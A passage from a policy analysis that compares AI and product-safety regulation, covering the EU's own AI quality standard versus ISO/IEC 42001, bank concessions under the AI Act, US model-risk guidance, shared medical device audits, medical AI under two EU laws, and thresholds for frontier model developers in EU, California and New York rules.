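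Critics can reply that having two standards makes firms pay for compliance twice. A supplier in Japan or the United States may need ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers and EN 18286 for the EU, each with its own audit and vocabulary. Other countries may then write their own versions. World Trade Organization rules encourage the use of international standards for this reason, although they allow exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The Commission's finding on risk looks like an attempt to show that this exception applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

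EN 18286 doesn't require a separate management system, so a firm can add the European requirements to the procedures it already has. This weakens the objection about cost. Much of the remaining cost is for work that ISO/IEC 42001 does not clearly require, such as setting acceptance limits before a test, so it isn't duplication. The repeated work is mostly in audits and documents, and nobody yet has good figures for it because the standard has been in use for less than two months.

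As a compromise, CEN and CENELEC could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and attached a European supplement on product safety. Firms would have kept one certificate and added to it. But the supplement would have had to replace the definition of risk and remove the free choice of controls. This would have changed so much of the ISO text that the shared name might have misled buyers.

Europe's decision to write its own quality management standard does not seem to have caused the postponement, since EN 18286 was the first of the standards to be ready. Had Europe accepted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, the standards on risk, data and accuracy would still have been missing. Critics have a stronger argument that Europe caused delays by writing its own standards in those areas, but only if suitable international standards existed, and the JRC found that they mostly did not.

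### Who writes the standards

Some critics think Europe relies too much on ISO. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, raised this concern with the Commission and argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It also asked about a February 2024 committee meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission (2025) replied that national standards bodies take turns hosting the meetings and choose the venue, and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath.

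The Commission also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. This figure is hard to interpret because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's membership list doesn't show employers. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with clients in the industry. The number of members is also a poor measure of influence because a large company, unlike a charity, can pay someone to attend every meeting.

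Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asking for public minutes and the experts' affiliations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, so EN 18286 should be available on request now that the Official Journal has cited it. But the Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different, because they have no legal effect and disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

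That reply is only partly convincing. By the time of the enquiry, the committee has settled most of the structure, and outsiders can't see which options it rejected or who opposed them. Experts may speak more frankly in private, but this doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs them. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to make the process more transparent.

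In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform that would allow EU law to also accept technical specifications from outside the official European standards bodies. This could shorten the wait for missing standards, but it could also encourage forum shopping, with companies taking their preferred text to whichever group would approve it most easily. Much would depend on the Commission's own review, and a dozen officials were already fully occupied with the drafts of a single committee.

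Admitting international standards more widely would probably not help ISO/IEC 42001 qualify. European standards bodies could always have adopted it, but the Commission rejected it because of its content. For it to qualify, ISO would have to change how the standard treats risk, or the EU would have to accept a presumption of conformity less closely tied to the people the Act protects.

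## Banks whose financial rules count towards AI law

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is the system's provider under the AI Act, so Article 17 requires it to have a quality management system. Under Article 17(4), a bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance is deemed to have most of the quality management system already, so most banks will not need the standard EN 18286 for this.

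Those governance rules are older than the AI Act and cover the whole bank. The main one, in the Capital Requirements Directive, requires clear lines of responsibility, internal controls and effective processes for managing the bank's risks. Bank supervisors review these arrangements regularly, so a second review under the Act would repeat much of their work.

### What Article 17(4) excuses

Compliance with the governance rules counts for ten of the thirteen elements in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17*, including testing procedures, data management, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, the bank still has to provide the other three under the Act:

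- Point (g) is the risk management system, which must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Point (h) is post-market monitoring, meaning that the bank collects data on how the system performs in use.
- Point (i) is a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

The paragraph also requires harmonised standards to be taken into account but gives no detail, so a cautious bank would probably still compare its procedures with EN 18286.

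Article 17 is about procedures, and the Act's requirements for the score itself still apply. For example, the bank does not need a separate AI Act procedure for managing data, but its data must still meet Article 10, which includes a duty to look for bias.

The credit-scoring firm cannot use Article 17(4) because it sells software and is not a financial institution. A bank that buys its score is a deployer and gets a different concession. Deployers normally have to monitor a high-risk system in use, but a bank that follows the financial governance rules that apply to it is deemed to have done so. This concession has no exceptions like those in Article 17(4) for points (g), (h) and (i).

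### Why the three elements were held back

The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the concessions for banks should be "limited" and are meant to avoid overlaps. It does not explain the three exceptions. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not contain them, so legislators added them during the negotiations.

The most likely reason for the three exceptions resembles the Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001. A bank's governance rules concern risks to the bank, and indirectly to its depositors, while the three excepted elements are the ones that most directly concern people outside it. For example, no banking rule on internal governance clearly requires a bank to record how many creditworthy applicants with seasonal income it rejected.

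Financial rules and the AI Act define reportable incidents differently. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on IT risk in finance, requires banks to report major IT incidents, which they identify by factors such as the number of clients affected, the downtime and the cost. If a scoring system worked without technical faults but led a bank to refuse people because of their ethnic origin, this would not be an IT incident. It could still be a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

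Article 73(9) of the AI Act supports this explanation. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the Act requires it to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. The legislators evidently thought that sector rules could handle much of the rest.

A bank can still save some work on the three exceptions, because the Act lets it build risk management and post-market monitoring into its existing procedures, provided it adds whatever is missing.

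### The European Banking Authority's mapping

On 21 November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common guidance for bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. It focused on credit scoring and compared the Act's requirements for high-risk systems with laws such as the capital rules, DORA and the directives on consumer credit and mortgages. It compared legal texts, so it could not show how well any bank tests its models.

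Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking law. The EBA described the Act as complementary, but expected banks to need some effort to combine the two. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise its existing ones.

One law can require far more than another without contradicting it. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* similarly warns that the EBA's finding does not mean that the two frameworks "integrate seamlessly". The Act's provisions better show how much work remains for a bank that builds its score.

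| Treatment under the Act | Duties |
|---|---|
| Compliance with governance rules is enough | Ten elements of the quality management system |
| The bank may use its existing procedures or files, but must meet the Act's requirements | Risk management, post-market monitoring, technical documentation, logs |
| No concession for banks | Data quality and bias, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment |

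Some banking rules are still relevant to the duties in the last row. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that automate credit decisions should have policies for detecting and preventing bias. Banks that use a model to calculate their capital must also show that its data represents their actual borrowers. A bank can reuse this work as evidence, but an authority does not have to accept it as compliance with the Act.

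For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common understanding of the Act among bank supervisors, help them cooperate with the authorities that enforce it, and advise the Commission's AI Office. Often the bank supervisor will also be the enforcer, because the Act gives financial supervisors that role by default for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. This should reduce repeated requests for the same file, but a bank supervisor may have little experience of judging whether a score is unfair to applicants.

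### US guidance on model risk

The United States has no equivalent of Article 17(4), because it has no federal AI law that a bank's compliance with financial rules could count towards. American bank supervisors have relied mainly on guidance about model risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which covered any quantitative model, from credit scores to interest rate forecasts.

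Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to check that a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. People who had not built the model had to be able to challenge it and get it changed, which the guidance called "effective challenge". Banks were also expected to review each model at least once a year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers relied heavily on this guidance.

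The April 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, keeps most of these ideas but is less demanding. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance drops the yearly review and lets banks decide how often to validate each model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve and the OCC previously had no asset threshold, while the third federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, used $1 billion.

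The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it was the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, and now it is the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The practical difference may be small, because the examples in the old guidance, such as losses and a damaged reputation, were also harms to the bank. But the new text never mentions loan applicants or discrimination. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin records that the supervisors also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance as well as soundness.

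SR 26-2 applies to ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The supervisors call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to their use of generative and agentic AI.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which follows the recent executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to look more closely where a failure would do more damage, so a simple program that can move money may deserve more attention than a sophisticated one that drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may consider the effect on customers and how representative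 the data are, among other factors, but that the framework sets no requirements for banks.

Oddly, this means a national bank's examiner has a document that mentions the effect on customers when the bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, but the main guidance on using a conventional score for the same decision is about the bank's finances.

Smaller banks will probably hear more about AI from their state regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

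### The Treasury's framework for financial firms

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial organisations. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as an adaptation of the NIST AI RMF to finance, including consumer protection. The framework is voluntary (Braswell, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*).

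The framework keeps NIST's four functions and their subcategories, and adds 230 control objectives, which are specific policies or steps for reducing a risk. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 under "govern", 47 under "map", 59 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with it. Each objective belongs to one NIST subcategory and one of NIST's principles, such as fairness or security. A reference guide gives five example controls for each objective and examples of the evidence a bank could keep.

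This is a closer link than Microsoft's crosswalk, which matched two documents that different people had written for different purposes. Here the later authors started from NIST's list and wrote more detailed tasks under each heading, so a bank that completes a task knows which NIST heading it falls under. But if NIST deletes a subcategory in its revision, the objectives beneath it will no longer match anything in NIST's list. Something similar has already happened with another source. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's references, and supervisors replaced SR 11-7 two months after the framework's release.

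The number of objectives that apply depends on a questionnaire about how far the bank has adopted AI. A bank at the lowest of four stages has 21 objectives, and one at the highest has all 230. The stages describe the whole organisation, which works less well for a small lender that buys a single AI product and uses it to decide every loan. Its technology would place it near the lowest stage, even though the importance of the decisions would place it near the highest. The lender fills in the questionnaire itself, so it could choose the lower stage to reduce its work.

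No federal supervisor has promised to treat following the framework as compliance with any requirement. A bank may still find the framework useful in an examination, but it doesn't provide the legal certainty that Article 17(4) gives a European bank.

Some state AI laws have deemed banks compliant on the basis of banking rules. Colorado's repealed 2024 act treated a bank as fully compliant if its supervisor examined it under published AI guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. SR 26-2 requires no audits, so it almost certainly would not have qualified. The Texas act is looser. A federally insured bank satisfies its ban on intentional discrimination by complying with all federal and state banking laws. Colorado's rule was safer for applicants because it tied the exemption to the specific work the act was meant to secure.

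### One credit score in both systems

Suppose a Spanish bank with an American subsidiary builds its own score and uses it in both countries. The table shows what it would have to do once the AI Act's duties apply in December 2027.

| Question about the score | In Spain | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict who will repay? | One test can serve banking supervision and the AI Act | One validation can serve SR 26-2 and the Treasury's framework |
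| Does it still work a year later? | One monitoring system, with added measures of the effect on people | One monitoring system, mainly for the bank's own results |
| Does it harm some groups of applicants? | The AI Act requires the bank to look for this | Lending law bans discrimination; wider testing is voluntary |
| Who hears about a harmful failure? | The AI Act authority, and the bank's IT supervisor if it is also an IT incident | SR 26-2 requires no report |

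Within each country, the bank can run most technical tests once and put the results in two files. It will repeat the tests of prediction and monitoring across the Atlantic, but Americans and Spaniards have different jobs, debts and credit records, so the second round doesn't duplicate the first. The bank does duplicate paperwork, because it describes the same model in two sets of terms.

A bank that buys the score from a supplier adds another round of testing, because it validates a product the supplier has already tested. SR 26-2 recommends this validation even when the supplier keeps its code secret. The second test provides new information as long as the bank runs it on its own borrowers.

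Harm to applicants is much harder to find than loss to the bank, because the bank sees what happens to only the people it lends to. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also lends to 5 of the 100 seasonal workers who will default and 150 of the 500 salaried applicants who will default.

| | Salaried | Seasonal |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 8,700 | 285 |
| Defaults | 150 (1.7%) | 5 (1.8%) |
| Good borrowers wrongly refused | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

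The bank's records contain the first two rows. A validator who compares predicted with actual defaults would find that the score works about equally well for both groups, and would probably approve it. Someone would have to collect the data for the last row separately, for example by lending to a random sample of people whom the score would refuse, or by checking whether refused applicants later repaid a loan from another bank.

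The bank also has little financial reason to look. It refuses 215 seasonal workers, of whom 120 would repay and 95 would not. If it earns €300 on a good loan and loses €5,000 on a bad one, lending to all 215 would earn €36,000 and lose €475,000. Refusing the whole group makes financial sense as long as the bank can't use the score to separate those who would repay from those who wouldn't. Better data might separate them, but the bank could gain at most €36,000 a year, which may not pay for the research.

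In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, national origin and some other traits, and many banks test their scores for this. Seasonal work is not a protected trait, so the 30% figure would matter legally only if seasonal work correlated with one. In July 2025, the OCC also told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, the usual form of unintended discrimination by a score. A bank that follows the fairness objectives in the Treasury's framework might find the problem, but following them is voluntary.

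The AI Act more clearly requires a Spanish bank that built the score to look for such harm. But the bank could miss the seasonal workers if it tests only on people who received loans, and the European standards that might forbid such testing are still drafts.

If the bank bought the score, the monitoring duty in point (h) falls on the firm that sold it, which needs the bank's data to fulfil that duty. The bank must assess the score's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but after that it is deemed to meet its own monitoring duty if it follows governance rules that mainly address its own risks. It could therefore track defaults carefully and never count wrongful refusals. The firm would benefit from a sales contract that requires the bank to send it data on rejected applicants.

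## Medical devices, shared audits and two EU laws for one product

A European bank can count its existing governance towards most of the quality system the AI Act requires. A medical device maker gets a smaller concession, since it may build on its existing quality system but must add whatever is missing. But device makers have far more experience than AI firms of sharing audits between countries and choosing their own assessors.

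### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets one audit of a manufacturer serve Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Private certification firms, called auditing organisations, check the manufacturer's procedures against ISO 13485, the international management system standard for medical devices, and against the extra requirements of each of the five countries where it sells. The manufacturer has a full audit every three years and a partial audit in each year between. The auditors grade each failure from 1 to 5 and send their report to the regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains the details.

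This is a form of mutual recognition of assessments. The five regulators also approve auditing organisations together. They watch three audits before recognising a new organisation and reassess it every year.

The joint approval matters because manufacturers choose and pay their auditing organisations, so an organisation could try to attract customers by being lenient. An organisation that loses its recognition loses it in all five countries, so it can't keep working under the least demanding regulator.

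Each regulator still decides for itself what to do with a report.

| Country | What the shared audit does | What the regulator keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Serves as evidence when a maker applies to sell a device | Judging whether the evidence is enough |
| Brazil | Can replace an inspection before the sale of higher-risk devices | Inspecting again any maker that failed its last Brazilian inspection |
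| Canada | Provides a certificate that all but the lowest-risk devices need | Licensing the device |
| Japan | Exempts most sites from an on-site inspection | Inspecting if the report raises doubts |
| United States | Replaces the FDA's routine inspections | Inspecting after a specific concern, and before approving the highest-risk devices |

None of the authorities approves a device just because its maker passed an audit. Discussing British plans to join the programme, *The Shape of Medical Devices Regulation in the United Kingdom* also notes that the quality system is only part of what an authority assesses before a device goes on sale.

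The EU is only an observer of the programme. It has had a separate arrangement with the United States for device assessments since a 1998 trade agreement. EU officials are comparing the programme with European device law and drafting a joint report template, according to *Call to manufacturers* (2026) by the industry association MedTech Europe.

### Participation and the quality of the audits

The programme had 229 manufacturing sites when it left its pilot phase in early 2017 and 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022. Abdoo (2022), in *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*, attributes part of this growth to Canada, which made the shared audit compulsory in 2019. The pilot suggests that Canada's decision mattered a great deal, since only 161 sites, about half the target, joined while participation was voluntary everywhere.

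By March 2026 the programme had 7,646 active sites. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, reports 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025. In a 2024 Japanese survey, 85% of organisations said the programme had reduced their on-site audits, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit.

Some of the audits add to the FDA's own inspections rather than replace them. The FDA reported at the same workshop that 65% of the programme's audits in 2025 took place outside the United States, compared with 21% of the FDA's inspections. The FDA can therefore read reports on many foreign factories that its inspectors might not have reached. It can also ask an auditor to follow up a whistleblower's complaint.

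South Korea uses the shared audit reports without being a full member. It normally reviews the documents instead of visiting the site, but it inspects if the audit found one grade 5 failure or two grade 4 failures. In 2025 it waived 40 initial inspections based on shared audits.

The best evidence on the quality of the audits is almost a decade old. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) describes a test in which four regulators each read the same 61 audit reports and judged whether they could base a decision on them. Only 36 of the reports (59%) were usable by all four regulators, short of the target of more than 80%. Three of the four met the target individually, and many of the weaker reports became usable once the auditor supplied more information. The programme then revised its report template. Canada didn't take part in the test because it relies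 on certificates rather than the reports.

The regulators had also planned to test whether they drew the same conclusions from the same report. They dropped the test before the pilot ended, saying that each assesses reports against different rules. This explanation is not very convincing, because the test covered only the quality requirements the countries share. A regulator that relies on a shared audit would want to know whether the others interpret the same evidence the same way.

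The pilot examined reports, so it can't show whether audited companies make safer devices. DQS, one of the auditing organisations, says the regulators planned to publish more detailed performance data in 2026.

The savings also depend on how many countries a maker sells in. *Barrier to Entry*, an article on access to new devices in Canada, cites reports of audit fees two to three times those of the previous Canadian system, with certification often costing between $35,000 and $80,000 a year. A company that sells in all five countries may still save money. For small companies that want to sell only in Canada, the shared audit replaces a single cheaper one, and some may decide not to sell there.

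### ISO 13485 becomes part of US law

On 2 February 2026 the FDA made ISO 13485 the basis of its quality rules. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the new regulation incorporates the 2016 edition of the standard. American makers that sold only in the United States could ignore ISO 13485, but now most of them have to follow it.

The shared audit seems to have contributed to this change. Abdoo, then an FDA associate commissioner, said the programme "played an integral role" in helping the agency draft the rule, although the speech was at the programme's own forum, where Abdoo had reason to praise it. Officials rarely credit an overlap between frameworks with bringing the rules closer together.

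The FDA kept some requirements of its own, for example on complaint records and labelling, and it still inspects companies that hold an ISO 13485 certificate. A new inspection process took effect on the same day as the rule, according to an FDA briefing for industry. Inspectors can now ask for internal audits and management reviews, which companies could withhold under the old rule. Staff may write these documents less frankly if they know the FDA could read them.

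NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, expects companies that manage ISO 13485 and FDA compliance separately to find the revised shared audit harder. For companies that already run one system for both, the change should mostly remove a second set of terms.

The FDA adopted a fixed edition of the ISO standard, so a revision by ISO will not automatically change US law. Texas instead tied its AI defence to the latest version of NIST's profile.

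The EU also accepts ISO 13485 as a harmonised standard for medical devices, although it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The difference makes sense because ISO 13485 is about making devices that are safe and meet regulatory requirements.

### How one device comes under two EU laws

Software that helps to diagnose patients is a medical device under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, or under a companion regulation if it analyses samples such as blood. If the software uses AI and device law requires a notified body to assess it, it is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. Most diagnostic AI requires this assessment. The same rule applies to an AI component that keeps a device safe.

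In June 2025 the national device authorities and the EU's AI Board issued joint guidance on how the two laws fit together, announced in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) summarises the guidance's main point, that these devices have to comply with both laws but makers can build the AI Act's duties into their existing processes.

Article 17(3) of the Act applies this principle to quality management. A maker with a quality system under device law may add the Act's thirteen elements to it instead of setting up a second system. Unlike a bank under Article 17(4), it can't assume that it already meets any of them. A device maker will often have good procedures for testing, suppliers and complaints, but may have none for, for example, choosing and labelling training data.

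The Act also avoids a second outside assessment. The notified body follows the procedure in device law and checks the AI requirements as part of it. The maker can keep one technical file for both laws.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Industry wanted more than this. An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the duties apply mainly through changes to the product law itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. The final deal left them in Section A.

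Machinery did move to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes this exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, and complains that medical devices didn't get one. The European Union justified the move by citing the specific nature of machinery. To avoid a gap between the AI Act and machinery law, it also required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

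Medical device makers could still get some relief if the Commission uses Article 2(13) to limit duties that device law already covers. Risk management duties seem a plausible candidate because device law has long dealt with harm to patients, but duties on bias in training data seem a poor one because device law has no equally specific rule. The Commission must also publish guidance by August 2027 on combining the two sets of duties.

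On 16 December 2025, while negotiators were still working on the Omnibus, the Commission made a separate proposal that would go much further. It would revise device law and move medical devices to Section B (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). According to a May 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, the proposal would write AI requirements into device law and make device law the main regime.

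Makers argue that a single law would spare them from proving the same thing twice. That is a good reason to combine the paperwork, but the effect on patients would depend on which AI requirements legislators kept in device law. Patients would lose little if the duty to examine training data for bias were copied over. If device law relied only on general rules on safety and performance, a maker could more easily argue that good average accuracy was enough.

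### One triage tool in the EU and the United States

Suppose a company sells software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company tests the software on 400 scans that show a bleed, and later retrains the model because it performs badly on older scanners.

| Scanner | Scans with a bleed | Found by the original model | Found after retraining |
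|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 360 | 346 (96%) | 338 (94%) |
| Older | 40 | 28 (70%) | 36 (90%) |
| All | 400 | 374 (93.5%) | 374 (93.5%) |

An auditor under the shared programme would check that the company planned the test, ran it and kept the results. The auditor could do this well without asking about older scanners. Someone who reviews the device itself, at the FDA or the notified body, is more likely to ask. The AI Act gives the European reviewer a clear basis for asking, because it requires test data that reflect the setting in which hospitals will use the system.

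The company can reuse much of its evidence, but it needs several separate decisions.

| Work | What one file can serve | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality procedures | ISO 13485 procedures serve the shared audit, the FDA's rules and EU device law | The AI Act's additions, such as data management |
| Accuracy | Both sides can use the same test results | The FDA usually compares the tool with one already on sale; the EU requires a clinical evaluation |
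| Data and bias | One breakdown of results by scanner, age and sex | Evidence that the data resemble American patients for the FDA, and European ones for the EU |
| Use by radiologists | One study of how they respond to the alerts, if hospitals work in similar ways | The AI Act's rules on human oversight |
| Incidents | One internal investigation | A report to each device authority; the AI Act adds breaches of fundamental rights |
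| Changes to the model | One comparison of the old and new versions | Permission to release the new version |

The list is long partly because the shared audit covers little that is specific to software. *Opportunities and Risks of UK Medical Device Reform* reports that stakeholders worried makers of medical software might need further documentation for individual countries even with the shared audit.

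Changes to the model are the most awkward item. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the retrained model stays within the plan, the company can release it without a new application.

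The AI Act has a similar rule, under which a planned change covered by the original assessment doesn't require a new one. EU device law has its own rules on when a notified body has to review a change. According to *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the joint guidance also covers predetermined changes. The company could use much the same plan in the US and the EU, but the FDA's approval of it would have no legal force in Europe. If the notified body rejected the plan, American hospitals could be using the new model while European ones were still using the old one.

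Approving a plan in advance is only as safe as the tests in it. If this plan only required the software to find at least 93% of all bleeds, the retrained model would pass. It still misses 26 bleeds, but 22 of them are now on newer scanners, up from 14. A hospital with only newer scanners would get a slightly worse product through an automatic update. A plan with a limit for each type of scanner would reveal the problem, and the company might then offer the two groups of hospitals different versions.

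Another difficulty is that the AI Act's transitional rules, which are meant to spare existing products, may delay some improvements to them. If the company lawfully sells the original model in the EU before the high-risk duties begin in August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The full set of duties would then apply, so the company would have a financial reason to leave the older scanners at 70%. Device law still requires it to deal with known risks, which should limit the temptation.

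### Choosing a lenient assessor in Europe

Two scandals shaped the EU's current device law. Under the directives it replaced, about 80 notified bodies competed for business. A maker could approach any that covered its type of product, and the certificate was valid throughout the EU. National authorities supervised the notified bodies with varying care.

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this system undercover. They posed as representatives of a fictitious Chinese company with a new metal hip implant. The implant was also fictitious, and the reporters had modelled its design on hips that had already injured patients. They found notified bodies willing to help such a product onto the market. A representative of one body assured them that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

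The investigation is strong evidence that a maker could have shopped around for a lenient assessor, and that some assessors used leniency to attract customers. It can't show how many real makers looked for one.

The other scandal involved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved file. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

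The PIP case is evidence of what an audit can miss when it examines procedures and records but not the product. People often cite it as a case of assessor shopping, but the evidence for that is weak, since TÜV Rheinland was a large, well-known assessor and PIP deceived it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. French and German courts have since disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

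The shared audit programme would have some of the same difficulty with a fraudulent company, because its routine audits are also announced. But it also allows unannounced audits, and regulators can still do their own inspections.

### What the 2017 regulation changed, and its cost

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 dealt with both problems. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again, and teams that include experts from the Commission and other member states now assess them. This makes it harder for a lenient national authority to keep a weak notified body designated. A maker can still change notified bodies, but it has to disclose whether another one has refused its application, or whether it withdrew an application before a decision, and the new body can then ask why.

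To prevent another scandal like PIP, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test product samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. The regulation also requires better clinical evidence and moves much medical software out of the lowest risk class, in which makers can certify their own products.

These add real safety work, but they left the EU short of assessors. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had been designated under it. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed more time. More than 21,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024.

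In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that makers met certain conditions. Without the extension, hospitals could have lost products they relied on. But the extension also let devices assessed under the discredited system stay on sale for years longer. Quickly closing the weak assessors gave makers fewer chances to shop for a lenient one, but it delayed the stricter checks meant to replace the old ones.

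The shortage also affected the shared audits, because some notified bodies carry those out too. In *Industry perspective*, an interview, a German device maker says that getting an MDSAP audit would take years because notified bodies lack capacity. This is one company's complaint, and more notified bodies have qualified since the regulation began to apply.

AI will add to their work, because a notified body that assesses the triage tool needs people who can judge training data and model updates as well as clinical evidence. The Digital Omnibus lets a notified body apply once for designation under both device law and the AI Act, where device law provides for this. It also temporarily lets existing device assessors check AI requirements if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions. These assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the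 preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the AI duties for devices begin. If the authorities take longer than those six months to process the applications, makers of diagnostic AI could face the same queue again.

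## Frontier AI developers under EU, California and New York rules

A company that trains a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can release it without outside certification, whereas a maker of diagnostic AI may have to wait for a notified body to assess its product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors mostly assess their own models and report the results to the authorities under three overlapping sets of rules: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

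### Which developers the rules cover

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models trained with less computation. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

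Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for models with systemic risk.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and applies from 1 January 2027.

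| Developer | Under EU law | Under the two state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion revenue | Full safety duties | No duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million revenue | Full safety duties | A short report on each new model, and incident reports |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $2 billion revenue | Full safety duties | Full duties |

Both states count the computing a developer uses to refine a model after its original training. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) therefore crosses the threshold.

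The civil penalties in both state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A small company with a very large model must report incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

### What developers have to assess and publish

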